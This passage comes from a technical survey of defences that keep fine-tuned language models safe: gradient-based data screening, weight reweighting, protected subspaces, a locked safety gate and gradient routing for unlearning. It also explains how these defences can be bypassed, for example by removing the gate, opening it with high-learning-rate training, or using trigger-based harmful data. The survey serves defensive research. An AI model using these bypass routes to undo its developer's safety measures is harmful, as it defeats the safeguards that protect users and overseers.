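He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested whether scores like these can find risky examples among data with no harmful content. They scored examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the gradient of safe answers to the same requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with 66.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples, 13.0% after 100 random ones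 and 3.8% after the 100 lowest-scoring. Many of the riskiest examples were lists or maths questions.

Raw dot products favoured short answers, so He and colleagues scaled each gradient to the same norm. They also needed both reference gradients, because the ranking failed when they used only the harmful one, with 46.6% compliance for the top 100 examples and 53.1% for the bottom 100.

### GradShield's score and threshold

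Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, replace the alignment loss with a simpler measure of safety. For a harmful prompt, they take the model's output score for "I" as the first word of its answer, as in "I cannot", and subtract its output score for "Sure". Calling this difference $S$, the harmfulness score of an example is

$$\tilde g(z) \cdot \nabla S$$

where $\tilde g(z)$ is the example's gradient after any rescaling by the optimiser. A high score marks a harmful example, the reverse of the influence score above, because $S$ rises as the model becomes safer while the alignment loss falls. Hu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, the average of this score over the course of training estimates how much safer the finished model would have been without the example. In practice they compute it once, at the original weights, with a single harmful prompt.

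The provider then follows this procedure:

1. Fine-tune on all the data and test the result on harmful requests. If it passes, release it.
2. Otherwise, score every example.
3. Drop the examples above a threshold and fine-tune the original model again on the rest.
4. Repeat the test. Lower the threshold if the model is still unsafe, or raise it if the model does badly on the user's task. Reject the job after a set number of attempts.

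GradShield chooses its threshold by fitting both a single bell curve and a mixture of two to the scores. If the mixture fits much better, the threshold separates the two groups. Otherwise, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, this removes about 2.3% of the examples, whether or not they are harmful.

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, for three kinds of harmful data. The obedience examples come from Qi and colleagues.

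| | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

GradShield beat both content filters on all three kinds of data. The better filter was within six points on harmful answers and toxic conversations, but 28 points behind on the obedience examples, which contain little for a content filter to detect. Summary quality barely changed. Results were similar for three other models and four other tasks, although accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by two or three points, which could be chance with only 100 test questions per task.

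One round of filtering was enough when up to 30% of the data was harmful. At 50%, the model failed to refuse 26% of requests after one round and 1% after two. At 90%, it failed to refuse 95% after one round and 25% after two.

Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is reliable, and they exclude attacks designed to pass it. A dataset that teaches the model to comply only when a request contains a secret trigger could pass the test at step 1, so GradShield would never score its examples. GradShield also needs the original model to be well aligned. The filter stopped working when they computed the scores with a model already trained on harmful data.

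### Antibody's weights

Antibody keeps every example but changes how much each one contributes to the batch gradient. It doesn't compute a dot product. For each request $x$, it compares the probability of the user's answer $y$ with that of a generic refusal $y_r$, then converts the results into weights that add up to 1 across the batch:

$$r_i = \ln \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i)}{P(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

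An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low weights. If three examples have scores of 2, 1 and −2, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. The second example may be harmless but unfamiliar to the model, yet it has much less influence than the first. The provider recomputes the weights at every step, so such an example can gain weight as the model learns the task.

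In the step-by-step test on GSM8K, adding the weights made the model much safer but lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. The extra refusal loss in Antibody's alignment stage raised accuracy to 15.1%. *Antibody* reports harmful scores between 1.2 and 1.5 for the full method on Llama-2-7B, tested on SST-2, AGNews and GSM8K with 20% harmful data. On AlpacaEval the harmful score was 24.2, better than Booster's but worse than Lisa's 11.4. On GSM8K, Antibody's score stayed below 1.3 as the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, while Booster's rose from 1.8 to 13.5.

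Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The protection weakened at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default in these experiments but the same as in GradShield's main tests.

The weights depend on the model's tendency to refuse the request. The obedience examples pair a harmless request with a compliant answer, so the model is unlikely to refuse and the examples would probably keep their weight. *Antibody* tests the weights only on openly harmful data.

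### Harm without outliers

Screening assumes that a few examples cause most of the damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra refusal training. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, which were either picked at random or ranked lowest by one of two gradient-based methods for finding risky data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

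| Extra refusal examples | Before fine-tuning | 100 random | Lowest-ranked, method of He and colleagues | Lowest-ranked, outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

The model collapsed even when it was fine-tuned on the examples that should have been safest. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting outliers are sufficient to cause the collapse but not necessary, because ordinary drift during fine-tuning is enough.

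The experiment is weaker evidence against screening than it looks, because the low-conflict examples in the table may not have been the safest ones available. Guo and colleagues describe their version of the first method as ranking examples only by similarity to a harmful gradient. This one-sided ranking failed for He and colleagues, whose bottom 100 examples produced 53.1% compliance. Their two-sided ranking produced 3.8% on an older model with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

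The training also damaged the model unusually badly. Fine-tuning all the weights of the original model on 100 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the score was 68.2 and only 2.4% of attacks succeeded, but this rose to 44.8% when LoRA was trained on 5,000 examples.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise harm but disrupts the last step, in which recognition leads to a refusal. They found that refusals became 11 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the final layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the broken one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This result is less informative because almost no computation follows the final layer, so copying its output nearly guarantees the same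 first word. Better evidence is that training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. If repair is this easy, a provider may do better to add examples of refusals than to search for the training examples that caused the damage.

A better score can still identify benign data that does little harm. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each example's update with two directions, one from a full run of harmful training and one from a full run of safety training. They ranked 5,000 examples and fine-tuned separate LoRA models on five sets of 1,000, from riskiest to safest. On the Dolly dataset, attack success was 79.8% with the riskiest set and 4.7% with the safest for Llama-3.1-8B, and 71.3% and 2.6% for Qwen3-8B. He and colleagues' gradient score ranked the sets correctly for Llama on Dolly, but for Qwen the set it ranked riskiest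 was the safest of the five.

So benign examples differ in risk, and screening with a good score can reduce the damage they cause. Wang and colleagues also tried their ranking when training all the weights of Qwen3-8B, but they used a tenth of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, and even the riskiest set produced only 10.7%. It is not yet known whether a good ranking would protect a model under Guo and colleagues' harsher training.

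### Choosing between screening and projection

Screening usually takes less computation than SafeGrad. Computing GradShield's scores takes about as long as one pass over the data, which Hu and colleagues put at 25% of a typical four-pass job. That figure excludes the second fine-tuning run. Including it, a contaminated job takes about nine passes' worth of computation instead of four, while a clean job adds only the safety test. SafeGrad roughly doubles the computation for every job, or nearly quadruples it with the KL loss.

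Computing the scores can take much less processor time still. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors, or about 0.03 seconds of processor time per example. They used a small model with 0.6 billion weights and computed gradients for only its last four blocks of layers.

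The main drawback of screening is that it can remove harmless examples, along with whatever they would have taught the model about the user's task. Hu and colleagues report task performance but not how many harmless examples GradShield removed. Reddy and colleagues always removed the top 20% of Tulu 3, nearly 188,000 examples, including 19.4% of one maths collection and 7.9% of another. The model mostly kept its general abilities, but at the same threshold a customer whose whole dataset resembled the first collection would lose about a fifth of it.

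Reddy and colleagues also measured how well gradient scores separate insecure code from similar secure code, since training on insecure code can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Those scores came from models already trained on the insecure code, and a provider screening new data wouldn't have such a model.

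Screening is weakest when the harm comes from many examples together. Suppose ten examples each raise the alignment loss by 0.02 and a thousand others each raise it by 0.001. Dropping the ten prevents a rise of 0.2, but the thousand still raise the loss by 1. Removing a fifth of Tulu 3 had a similarly partial effect. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request then succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model, down from 47.7%. A filter that judged the text itself only reduced the rate to 47.3%.

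Scores computed before training can also go out of date. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the weights moved quickly in a harmful direction at first, but safety fell only slightly. Most of the loss came later, when the weights were moving more slowly, so a given amount of movement did more damage than it had earlier. Projection handles this better because it recomputes the alignment gradient at every step and removes even a small conflict with it from the batch gradient. But it leaves most of an openly harmful example's gradient in place, so a provider with the resources for both methods could drop the clear outliers first and project the gradients of the remaining examples.

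## Fixed protected subspaces and layers that block gradients

A provider can avoid SafeGrad's recurring computation by choosing the protected directions once, before any customer uploads data. It can then enforce the restriction with a penalty in the loss, a fixed matrix inside the LoRA update, or an extra layer that blocks gradients during backpropagation. However, like OGPSA's one-time subspace, the chosen directions can go out of date.

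### AsFT and the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, take their direction from the same weight difference as Safe LoRA, between an aligned model and its base version, but use it throughout training. Write $d$ for the difference and $\Delta W$ for the change that fine-tuning has made so far. AsFT splits $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a remainder, and adds a penalty on the remainder to the user's loss:

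$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|_2, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

Here $C$ is the projection onto the alignment direction and $I$ is the identity matrix. The optimiser can still move the weights away from the alignment direction, but only if this lowers the user's loss by more than it raises the penalty. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, and the default is 1.

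To motivate AsFT, Yang and colleagues shifted the weights of three models and measured how far each could move before it became unsafe. Llama-2-7B could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2-7B and 67 for Gemma-2-9B. They call this uneven safe region a narrow safety basin. The harmful direction varies with the data and is hard to identify in advance, so AsFT instead penalises any weight movement orthogonal to the alignment direction.

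On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% harmful data, AsFT lowered the average harmful score over four tasks from 35.5 to 6.9 and slightly raised accuracy. Safe LoRA lowered the score to 14.5. When Yang and colleagues raised the harmful share to 20% on AGNews, the score was 6.0 with AsFT and 46.8 without it. Llama-3-8B was harder to protect, and AsFT lowered its score from 73.6 to 15.2.

### Why AsFT doesn't contradict SafeGrad

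*SafeGrad* projects a conflicting user gradient so that it is orthogonal to the alignment gradient, while AsFT penalises movement orthogonal to the alignment direction. These rules are not opposites, because the alignment gradient and the alignment direction are different vectors. The alignment direction is the total change in the weights during alignment, and it stays fixed. The alignment gradient is the slope of the safety loss at the current weights, so it changes at every step and can be perpendicular to the alignment direction.

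Suppose a model has three weights, and alignment moved them from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0). Near that point, the alignment loss is the square of the second weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights to (4, 0.5, 0), the alignment gradient is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the alignment direction. The next step on the user's data would move the weights by (1, 1, 1). SafeGrad's projection removes the second entry and leaves (1, 0, 1), while a very strong AsFT penalty leaves (1, 0, 0). Both methods block the change in the second weight, which would make refusals less likely, but AsFT also blocks the change in the third weight, which doesn't affect safety.

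AsFT also applies no penalty when fine-tuning moves the weights backwards along $d$, which is dangerous because that direction leads to the unaligned base model.

### Whether the direction matters

Almost every direction in a large model is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, so AsFT's penalty may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the alignment direction and harmful updates, against 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as a sign that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to alignment. But in a matrix with 16.8 million entries, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. The figure for harmful updates is not far from that, and the figure for random directions is strangely high. Yang and colleagues also computed directions for harmless fine-tuning but left them out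 of the table. If those are equally orthogonal to alignment, the penalty restrains harmless fine-tuning just as much as harmful fine-tuning.

The work on safety basins that AsFT builds on found that models stay safe under moderate random perturbations. These perturbations are also almost entirely orthogonal to the alignment direction, so orthogonal movement can't be dangerous in general.

If $d$ is a single long vector, the formula for $C$ keeps one direction and the penalty covers nearly the whole update. But the penalty disappears if $d$ is a square matrix of full rank, because then $C = I$. A version that works for whole matrices therefore has to use an approximation or keep only the strongest directions of $d$.

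Yang and colleagues tested the opposite penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, and harmful scores stayed high at every strength. That result fits either explanation, because restraining a tiny part of an update does little to the rest. An ordinary penalty on the size of $\Delta W$ would be a better control. Their variant for models without a public base version is suggestive. It estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from only those directions. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the harmful score was 14.8 with no defence, 9.0 with the variant and 3.2 with AsFT, so restraining a few directions reduced harm less than restraining nearly all of them.

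Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2 and tested its general knowledge on MMLU. The original model scored 46.1%, the model fine-tuned without a defence scored 42.5%, and the model fine-tuned with AsFT scored 40.5%. This suggests that AsFT's penalty does not simply keep the model close to its starting point, because such a penalty should have preserved more knowledge than no penalty.

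*CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same kind of weight difference to edit a LoRA update after training. It splits each layer's update into four blocks, according to whether they lie inside or outside the main alignment directions on the layer's input and output sides. It then solves for the smallest change to the update, subject to a penalty on each block based on its relative energy. Like AsFT, it relies on directions that may not be specific to safety, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

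### GuardSpace and the null space

GuardSpace, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, protects the model's outputs on harmful prompts instead of a direction in its weights. It uses the null space of the activations those prompts produce, meaning the set of directions at right angles to all of those activations. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and two harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The third input is zero in both, so the null space is the third axis. A weight change that multiplies only the third input can't alter the layer's output on either prompt, but it can alter the output on a harmless prompt with the activation (1, 0, 3).

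Let the columns of $X$ be the activations that a collection of harmful prompts produces in one layer, and let $P$ be the projector onto their null space, so that $PX = 0$. GuardSpace replaces the usual LoRA update $BA$ with $BAP$. For any $A$ and $B$,

$$(W + BAP)X = WX + BA(PX) = WX$$

This holds whatever values the optimiser gives $A$ and $B$, so AdamW's rescaling can't undo it. It also holds through every layer, because if the first layer's output on a harmful prompt stays the same, the second layer receives the same input, and so on to the last layer.

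The equation covers only the collected prompts and the first word of each answer. Later words of the answer produce activations that $X$ doesn't contain, and rewording a prompt also changes its activations. In both cases, GuardSpace depends on the new activations resembling the collected ones.

To find $P$, the provider computes $XX^\top$ and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, which are the directions in which the activations have no component. With many prompts, there may be no such directions. Most of Llama-2-7B's layers take 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each would give 5,200 activation vectors, enough to span the whole input space. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that in the last layer of two other models, the exact null space vanished after 13 to 91 harmful question–answer pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. A practical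 projector then has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, so the equation holds only approximately.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) applies the same idea to protect a model's reasoning. It writes the update as $BCN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are a basis of the null space, which the paper describes as estimated and approximate. The optimiser trains only $B$ and $C$, so the update can't leave the estimated space and needs no separate projector.

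### Splitting the weights

GuardSpace also splits each pre-trained weight matrix before training starts. It multiplies $W$ by $XX^\top$ to magnify the directions that harmful prompts activate most. It then applies singular value decomposition to the product and multiplies by the inverse of $XX^\top$ to undo the magnification. This rewrites the original matrix as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. The provider freezes the strong patterns as safety-relevant and uses the 128 weakest as the starting values of $A$ and $B$. Subtracting the starting value of $BAP$ from the frozen weights keeps the model's initial behaviour the same.

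Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% harmful data. The table gives harmful scores.

| | GSM8K | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 17.6 |
| Split weights, no projector | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Projector, no split | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Both | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The projector provides nearly all the protection. Splitting the weights without the projector barely helped on GSM8K, and on AGNews it left the model far more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. The safety-relevant patterns stayed frozen in those runs, but training that started from the supposedly irrelevant ones still removed the refusals. Freezing the weights that matter most for refusing therefore doesn't protect the model by itself, because a change elsewhere can override them.

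### How well GuardSpace protects

The next table compares GuardSpace with earlier defences on the same model, again by harmful score. The last column shows average performance on the four tasks.

| | SST-2 | AGNews | GSM8K | Dialogue summaries | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 34.6 |
| Undefended | 48.0 | 17.6 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2 | 5.6 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 60.4 |
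| AsFT | 6.0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 62.8 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 64.4 |

On GSM8K, AsFT's score rose from 2.4 with clean data to 20.8 with 20% harmful data, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2 and 3.6. GuardSpace protected some other models less well, scoring 12.4 on Mistral-7B and 12.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, though both models had scored about 10 before any fine-tuning. Its gain in task performance may come from training additions of rank 128, while the other methods used rank 8.

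Building the projector from more harmful prompts lowered the harmful score, up to a point. On GSM8K, the score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and 4.4 with 220, and larger collections brought little further improvement. The source of the prompts made only a small difference.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested a kind of harm that the projector had not covered. They built the projector from hateful prompts about gender, race, nationality and religion, then tested the model on 340 prompts about disability. After fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.6, the same as before, compared with 34.4 for ordinary LoRA. This shows that the protection transfers between targets of hateful speech, which are much more alike than hateful speech and malware. The main experiments are a broader test, because the projector's prompts and the test requests came from different collections.

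In the control with a random projector, attack success stayed close to 100% from the first epoch, whereas with no projector it stayed low for about six epochs before climbing past 20%. Restricting an update to a random subspace shouldn't break refusals faster than leaving it unrestricted, so the random projector probably did some other damage. We therefore can't use this control to judge how a fair random restriction would compare.

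### A gate for published weights

Huang, Zeng and colleagues use null spaces to protect models that leave the provider's control. They assume the provider publishes most of the weights for anyone to train but keeps a small safety component locked, for example by encrypting it. This component, called a Unidirectional Safety Gate, comes after the last of the model's main layers. Activations pass forward through the gate as usual, but when the example is harmful, no gradient passes backward, so the example does not update the layers before the gate.

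The gate consists of a "cubic layer" and an "inverse adapter". Write $h$ for the activation of one token as a row of numbers. The provider collects such activations from harmful question–answer pairs and builds a fixed matrix $M$ that projects onto their null space. The cubic layer multiplies $h$ by a single number:

$$y = s\,h, \qquad s = h M h^\top$$

The number $s$ is the squared length of the part of $h$ that lies in the null space, so it is close to zero for harmful examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains the factor $hM$, which is also close to zero, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues say this is why the layer blocks gradients. The inverse adapter then restores the original activation by computing $y\,(y M y^\top)^{-1/3}$, which works because $y M y^\top$ equals $s^3$. On 500 harmless examples, the restored model's most likely next word always matched the original's.

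Because the two parts together return $h$ unchanged, the chain rule implies that gradients pass through the pair unchanged as well. The inverse adapter magnifies them by exactly as much as the cubic layer shrinks them. What actually blocks the gradient is an explicit threshold, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues added partly because small leftover gradients can grow again on the way back. For each example, the gate computes the ratio

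$$r = \frac{\|hM\|}{\|h\|}$$

and sets the gradient to zero if $r$ is at or below a fixed value. If the harmful activations all lie along the first of two axes, an activation of (2, 0.1) has a ratio of 0.05 and one of (2, 1) has a ratio of 0.45, so a threshold of 0.1 blocks the first and passes the second. This test needs neither the cubic layer nor the inverse adapter. In effect, the gate is a screening method built into the network, which discards training examples whose activations resemble the provider's harmful ones.

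### Results under a matching attack

Huang, Zeng and colleagues attacked each model with supervised training on its last five layers at a learning rate of 0.00004. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and harmful data | Before | Undefended | Booster | Antibody | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
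| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 30 | 13.5 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 62 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 43.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

The gate's scores match the original model's exactly, but the design of the test made that nearly certain. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the provider had used to build the gate. For BeaverTails, the provider's reference set also covered the attacker's data. The threshold was the highest ratio in the reference set, so the gate blocked every example and left no gradient for training. The comparison with Booster and Antibody is therefore weak evidence of how the gate would perform against an attacker who uses new data.

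Harmless training data is a fairer test of the threshold. All of it passed in the JailbreakBench and HarmBench settings. In the BeaverTails setting, where the safe examples are closer in subject to the harmful ones, 79% passed for Qwen and 69% for Llama. An honest user would lose the rest without knowing it. A larger reference set makes this worse. With a target of blocking 95% of harmful examples, all safe examples passed when the provider built the gate from about 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% did with 500.

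The gate can also fail as the layers before it change. In another experiment, Huang, Zeng and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and trained Qwen3-14B on data that their appendix describes as harmless but that differed from the reference set. At a learning rate of 0.00004, the gate still blocked every harmful example but let through only 59% of safe ones. At 0.0003, it blocked none of the harmful examples. An attacker could therefore open the gate with a short run on harmless data at a high learning rate, then start the harmful training.

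The gate also does not protect the output layer, which turns the final activation into word probabilities. This layer comes after the gate, so harmful examples can still change it if the attacker is free to train it. The attack experiments did not train the output layer.

### Who has to keep the restriction in place

The gate protects published weights only while it stays in the model. Its two parts cancel out in the forward pass, so deleting both leaves the original model working normally and fully trainable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who remove, bypass or replace the component because they say this takes much more effort than ordinary fine-tuning. That isn't true of a component that anyone can simply delete. They propose training a single block to imitate both the inverse adapter and the main layer after it, so that the safeguard is no longer a separate part, and describe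 this as a preliminary feasibility check. In the tested models, the gate comes after the last main layer, so there is no later layer to merge it with.

AsFT and GuardSpace work only within a fine-tuning service, and they need different kinds of control. AsFT needs the base model's weights but no safety data. The provider must also control the loss function, because customers who can change it, as on Tinker, could leave out AsFT's penalty.

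GuardSpace needs a few hundred harmful prompts, without answers. Preparing each model takes 17 to 24 minutes and 44 to 58 GB of GPU memory. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report no overhead during training, but the provider has to store the projectors, and a projector for a layer with 4,096 inputs contains 16.8 million numbers. Because the projector is part of the model and works with any loss or optimiser, a company that runs the hardware could let customers control both and still keep the projector in place.

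## Gradient routing: deciding which weights learn from which data

Gradient routing is meant to remove unwanted knowledge, such as virology, from a model, whereas Booster, gradient projection and fixed subspaces are meant to preserve the model's refusals. During the original training, the developer confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights, then deletes those weights before releasing the model. The released model may still answer harmful requests, but it should lack the knowledge to answer them well.

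### Masks in the backward pass

Training on an example takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction layer by layer. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the loss to find the gradient for each weight. Cloud and colleagues change only the backward pass. If $v$ is the output of one part of the network and $u$ runs over the later parts that use it, they replace the usual derivative of the loss $L$ with

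$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks a modified derivative, and $\alpha_{(v,u)}$ is the multiplier for the connection from $v$ to $u$, which can differ between training examples. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives ordinary training.

This takes one extra line of code per layer. The layer's output $x$ becomes $m\,x + (1-m)\,\bar{x}$, where $m$ is the mask and $\bar{x}$ is a copy of $x$ that the training algorithm treats as a constant. The two terms add up to $x$, so the prediction doesn't change. But the gradient passes only through the first term, so $m = 0$ stops it. The developer sets the masks from labels, which can apply to whole documents or single words.

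### An example with two blocks

Suppose a model has a core block with weight $a$ and a removable block with weight $b$, both starting at 0, and its prediction is $a + b$. On virology text the correct prediction is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 1)^2$. The initial gradient is −1 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, one ordinary training step moves both weights to 0.5 and makes the prediction correct. If the developer deletes the removable block, the prediction falls only to 0.5, so half of what the model learned remains.

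With routing, the mask stops the gradient from reaching $a$. The first step moves $b$ to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and further steps bring it close to 1, while $a$ stays at 0. Deleting $b$ returns the prediction to 0, as if the model had never been trained on the text.

Now suppose the developer failed to label some of the virology text. Once $b$ is close to 1, the model already predicts that text well, so the gradient is close to zero and $a$ hardly changes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Filtering, a simpler method, leaves unwanted text out of the training data, but any document the filter misses trains the core weights as usual. Absorption is therefore the main reason to prefer routing to filtering. It depends on the order of the data, though. If the unlabelled text had come first, $a$ and $b$ would have learned equally from it.

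### Expand, route and ablate

The original unlearning procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add new, randomly initialised neurons to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch, but on selected words in the unwanted texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. The rate can even be negative, which trains the original neurons to predict those words worse.
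3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They treated the fifth of the stories that contained words such as "forest" or "tree" as unwanted. They compared the procedure with data filtering and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text. They then retrained each model on 64 unwanted stories to see whether the knowledge would come back.

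When some of the unwanted stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than any other method, including filtering, both before and after the retraining. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust, and routing did only about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for routing's general damage to the model. That damage was considerable and grew with the amount of data they routed.

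They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than virology. After 32 training steps on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, which is a very weak attack, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The increase on biology was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, which suggests that the neurons had absorbed related knowledge.

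### Labels and locations instead of directions

Gradient routing uses data labels to decide which part of the network learns from each example. Unlike Booster and SafeGrad, it doesn't rely on estimating a gradient direction, so a poor estimate can't make it fail. However, it can fail if the labels are wrong, or if the unwanted knowledge overlaps with knowledge the developer wants to keep.

The mask is part of the training code, so it no longer operates once an attacker has the weights, and the attacker's gradients reach every remaining weight at full strength. Routing leaves no direction blocked, so the objection that harmful gradients can get round a blocked direction doesn't apply in its usual form. The protection routing gives depends on how much the attacker has to reteach the model.

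Deleting knowledge also doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests. A model with no knowledge of virology could still write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, since neither takes specialist knowledge. Routing would therefore probably do little to lower the harmful scores in the Booster and SafeGrad experiments. None of the routing experiments on removing knowledge measured refusals.

### Selective Gradient Masking

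Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, develop a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons for the unwanted knowledge. The remaining weights are the core. They then sort the training data into three groups and treat each differently.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
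|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model | Core gradients set to zero | Removable |
| Labelled as wanted | Removable weights set to zero | Normal | Core |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Normal | All |

After training, the removable weights are permanently set to zero. The rule for wanted data prepares the model for this by training the core to work without them.

SGTM differs from the original method mainly in masking the gradients of the weights themselves, after the backward pass has computed them all. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of the neurons' outputs. This stopped the signal from travelling back to earlier layers, which disrupted their training, but still let unwanted data change the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs onward. In the Wikipedia experiment below, the original method's final losses were similar to those of a model trained on filtered data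 a fifth of the way through its training.

AdamW's rescaling can't undo these masks as it can undo a projection, because a zero gradient stays zero at any scale. AdamW's momentum can still move the core weights while the model trains on unwanted text, but only along earlier gradients from data that was allowed to update them.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses some of them. Whenever any labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original form of routing. With 1% of the labels missing, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter. However, the model learned English somewhat less well. Its final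 loss on English was about what a model trained with the 99% filter reached after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish got into the core, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as SGTM, and divided it by the amount of unlabelled Spanish that SGTM had seen:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

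With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000. That is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100%, by definition, for filtering. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-weight model with up to 40% of the labels missing. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights.

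These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign far too low a probability to Spanish words, which inflates the loss even if the model retains some ability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training a small adjustment to each word's probability, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because the two languages mostly use different words.

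They also looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a model they had trained with perfect labels. When they ran Spanish text through it without masks, the removable weights received much larger gradients, relative to their size, than the core weights did. This confirms that unlabelled text mostly changes the removable weights once the separation exists, but it doesn't show that the separation would form as cleanly with poor labels.

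### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

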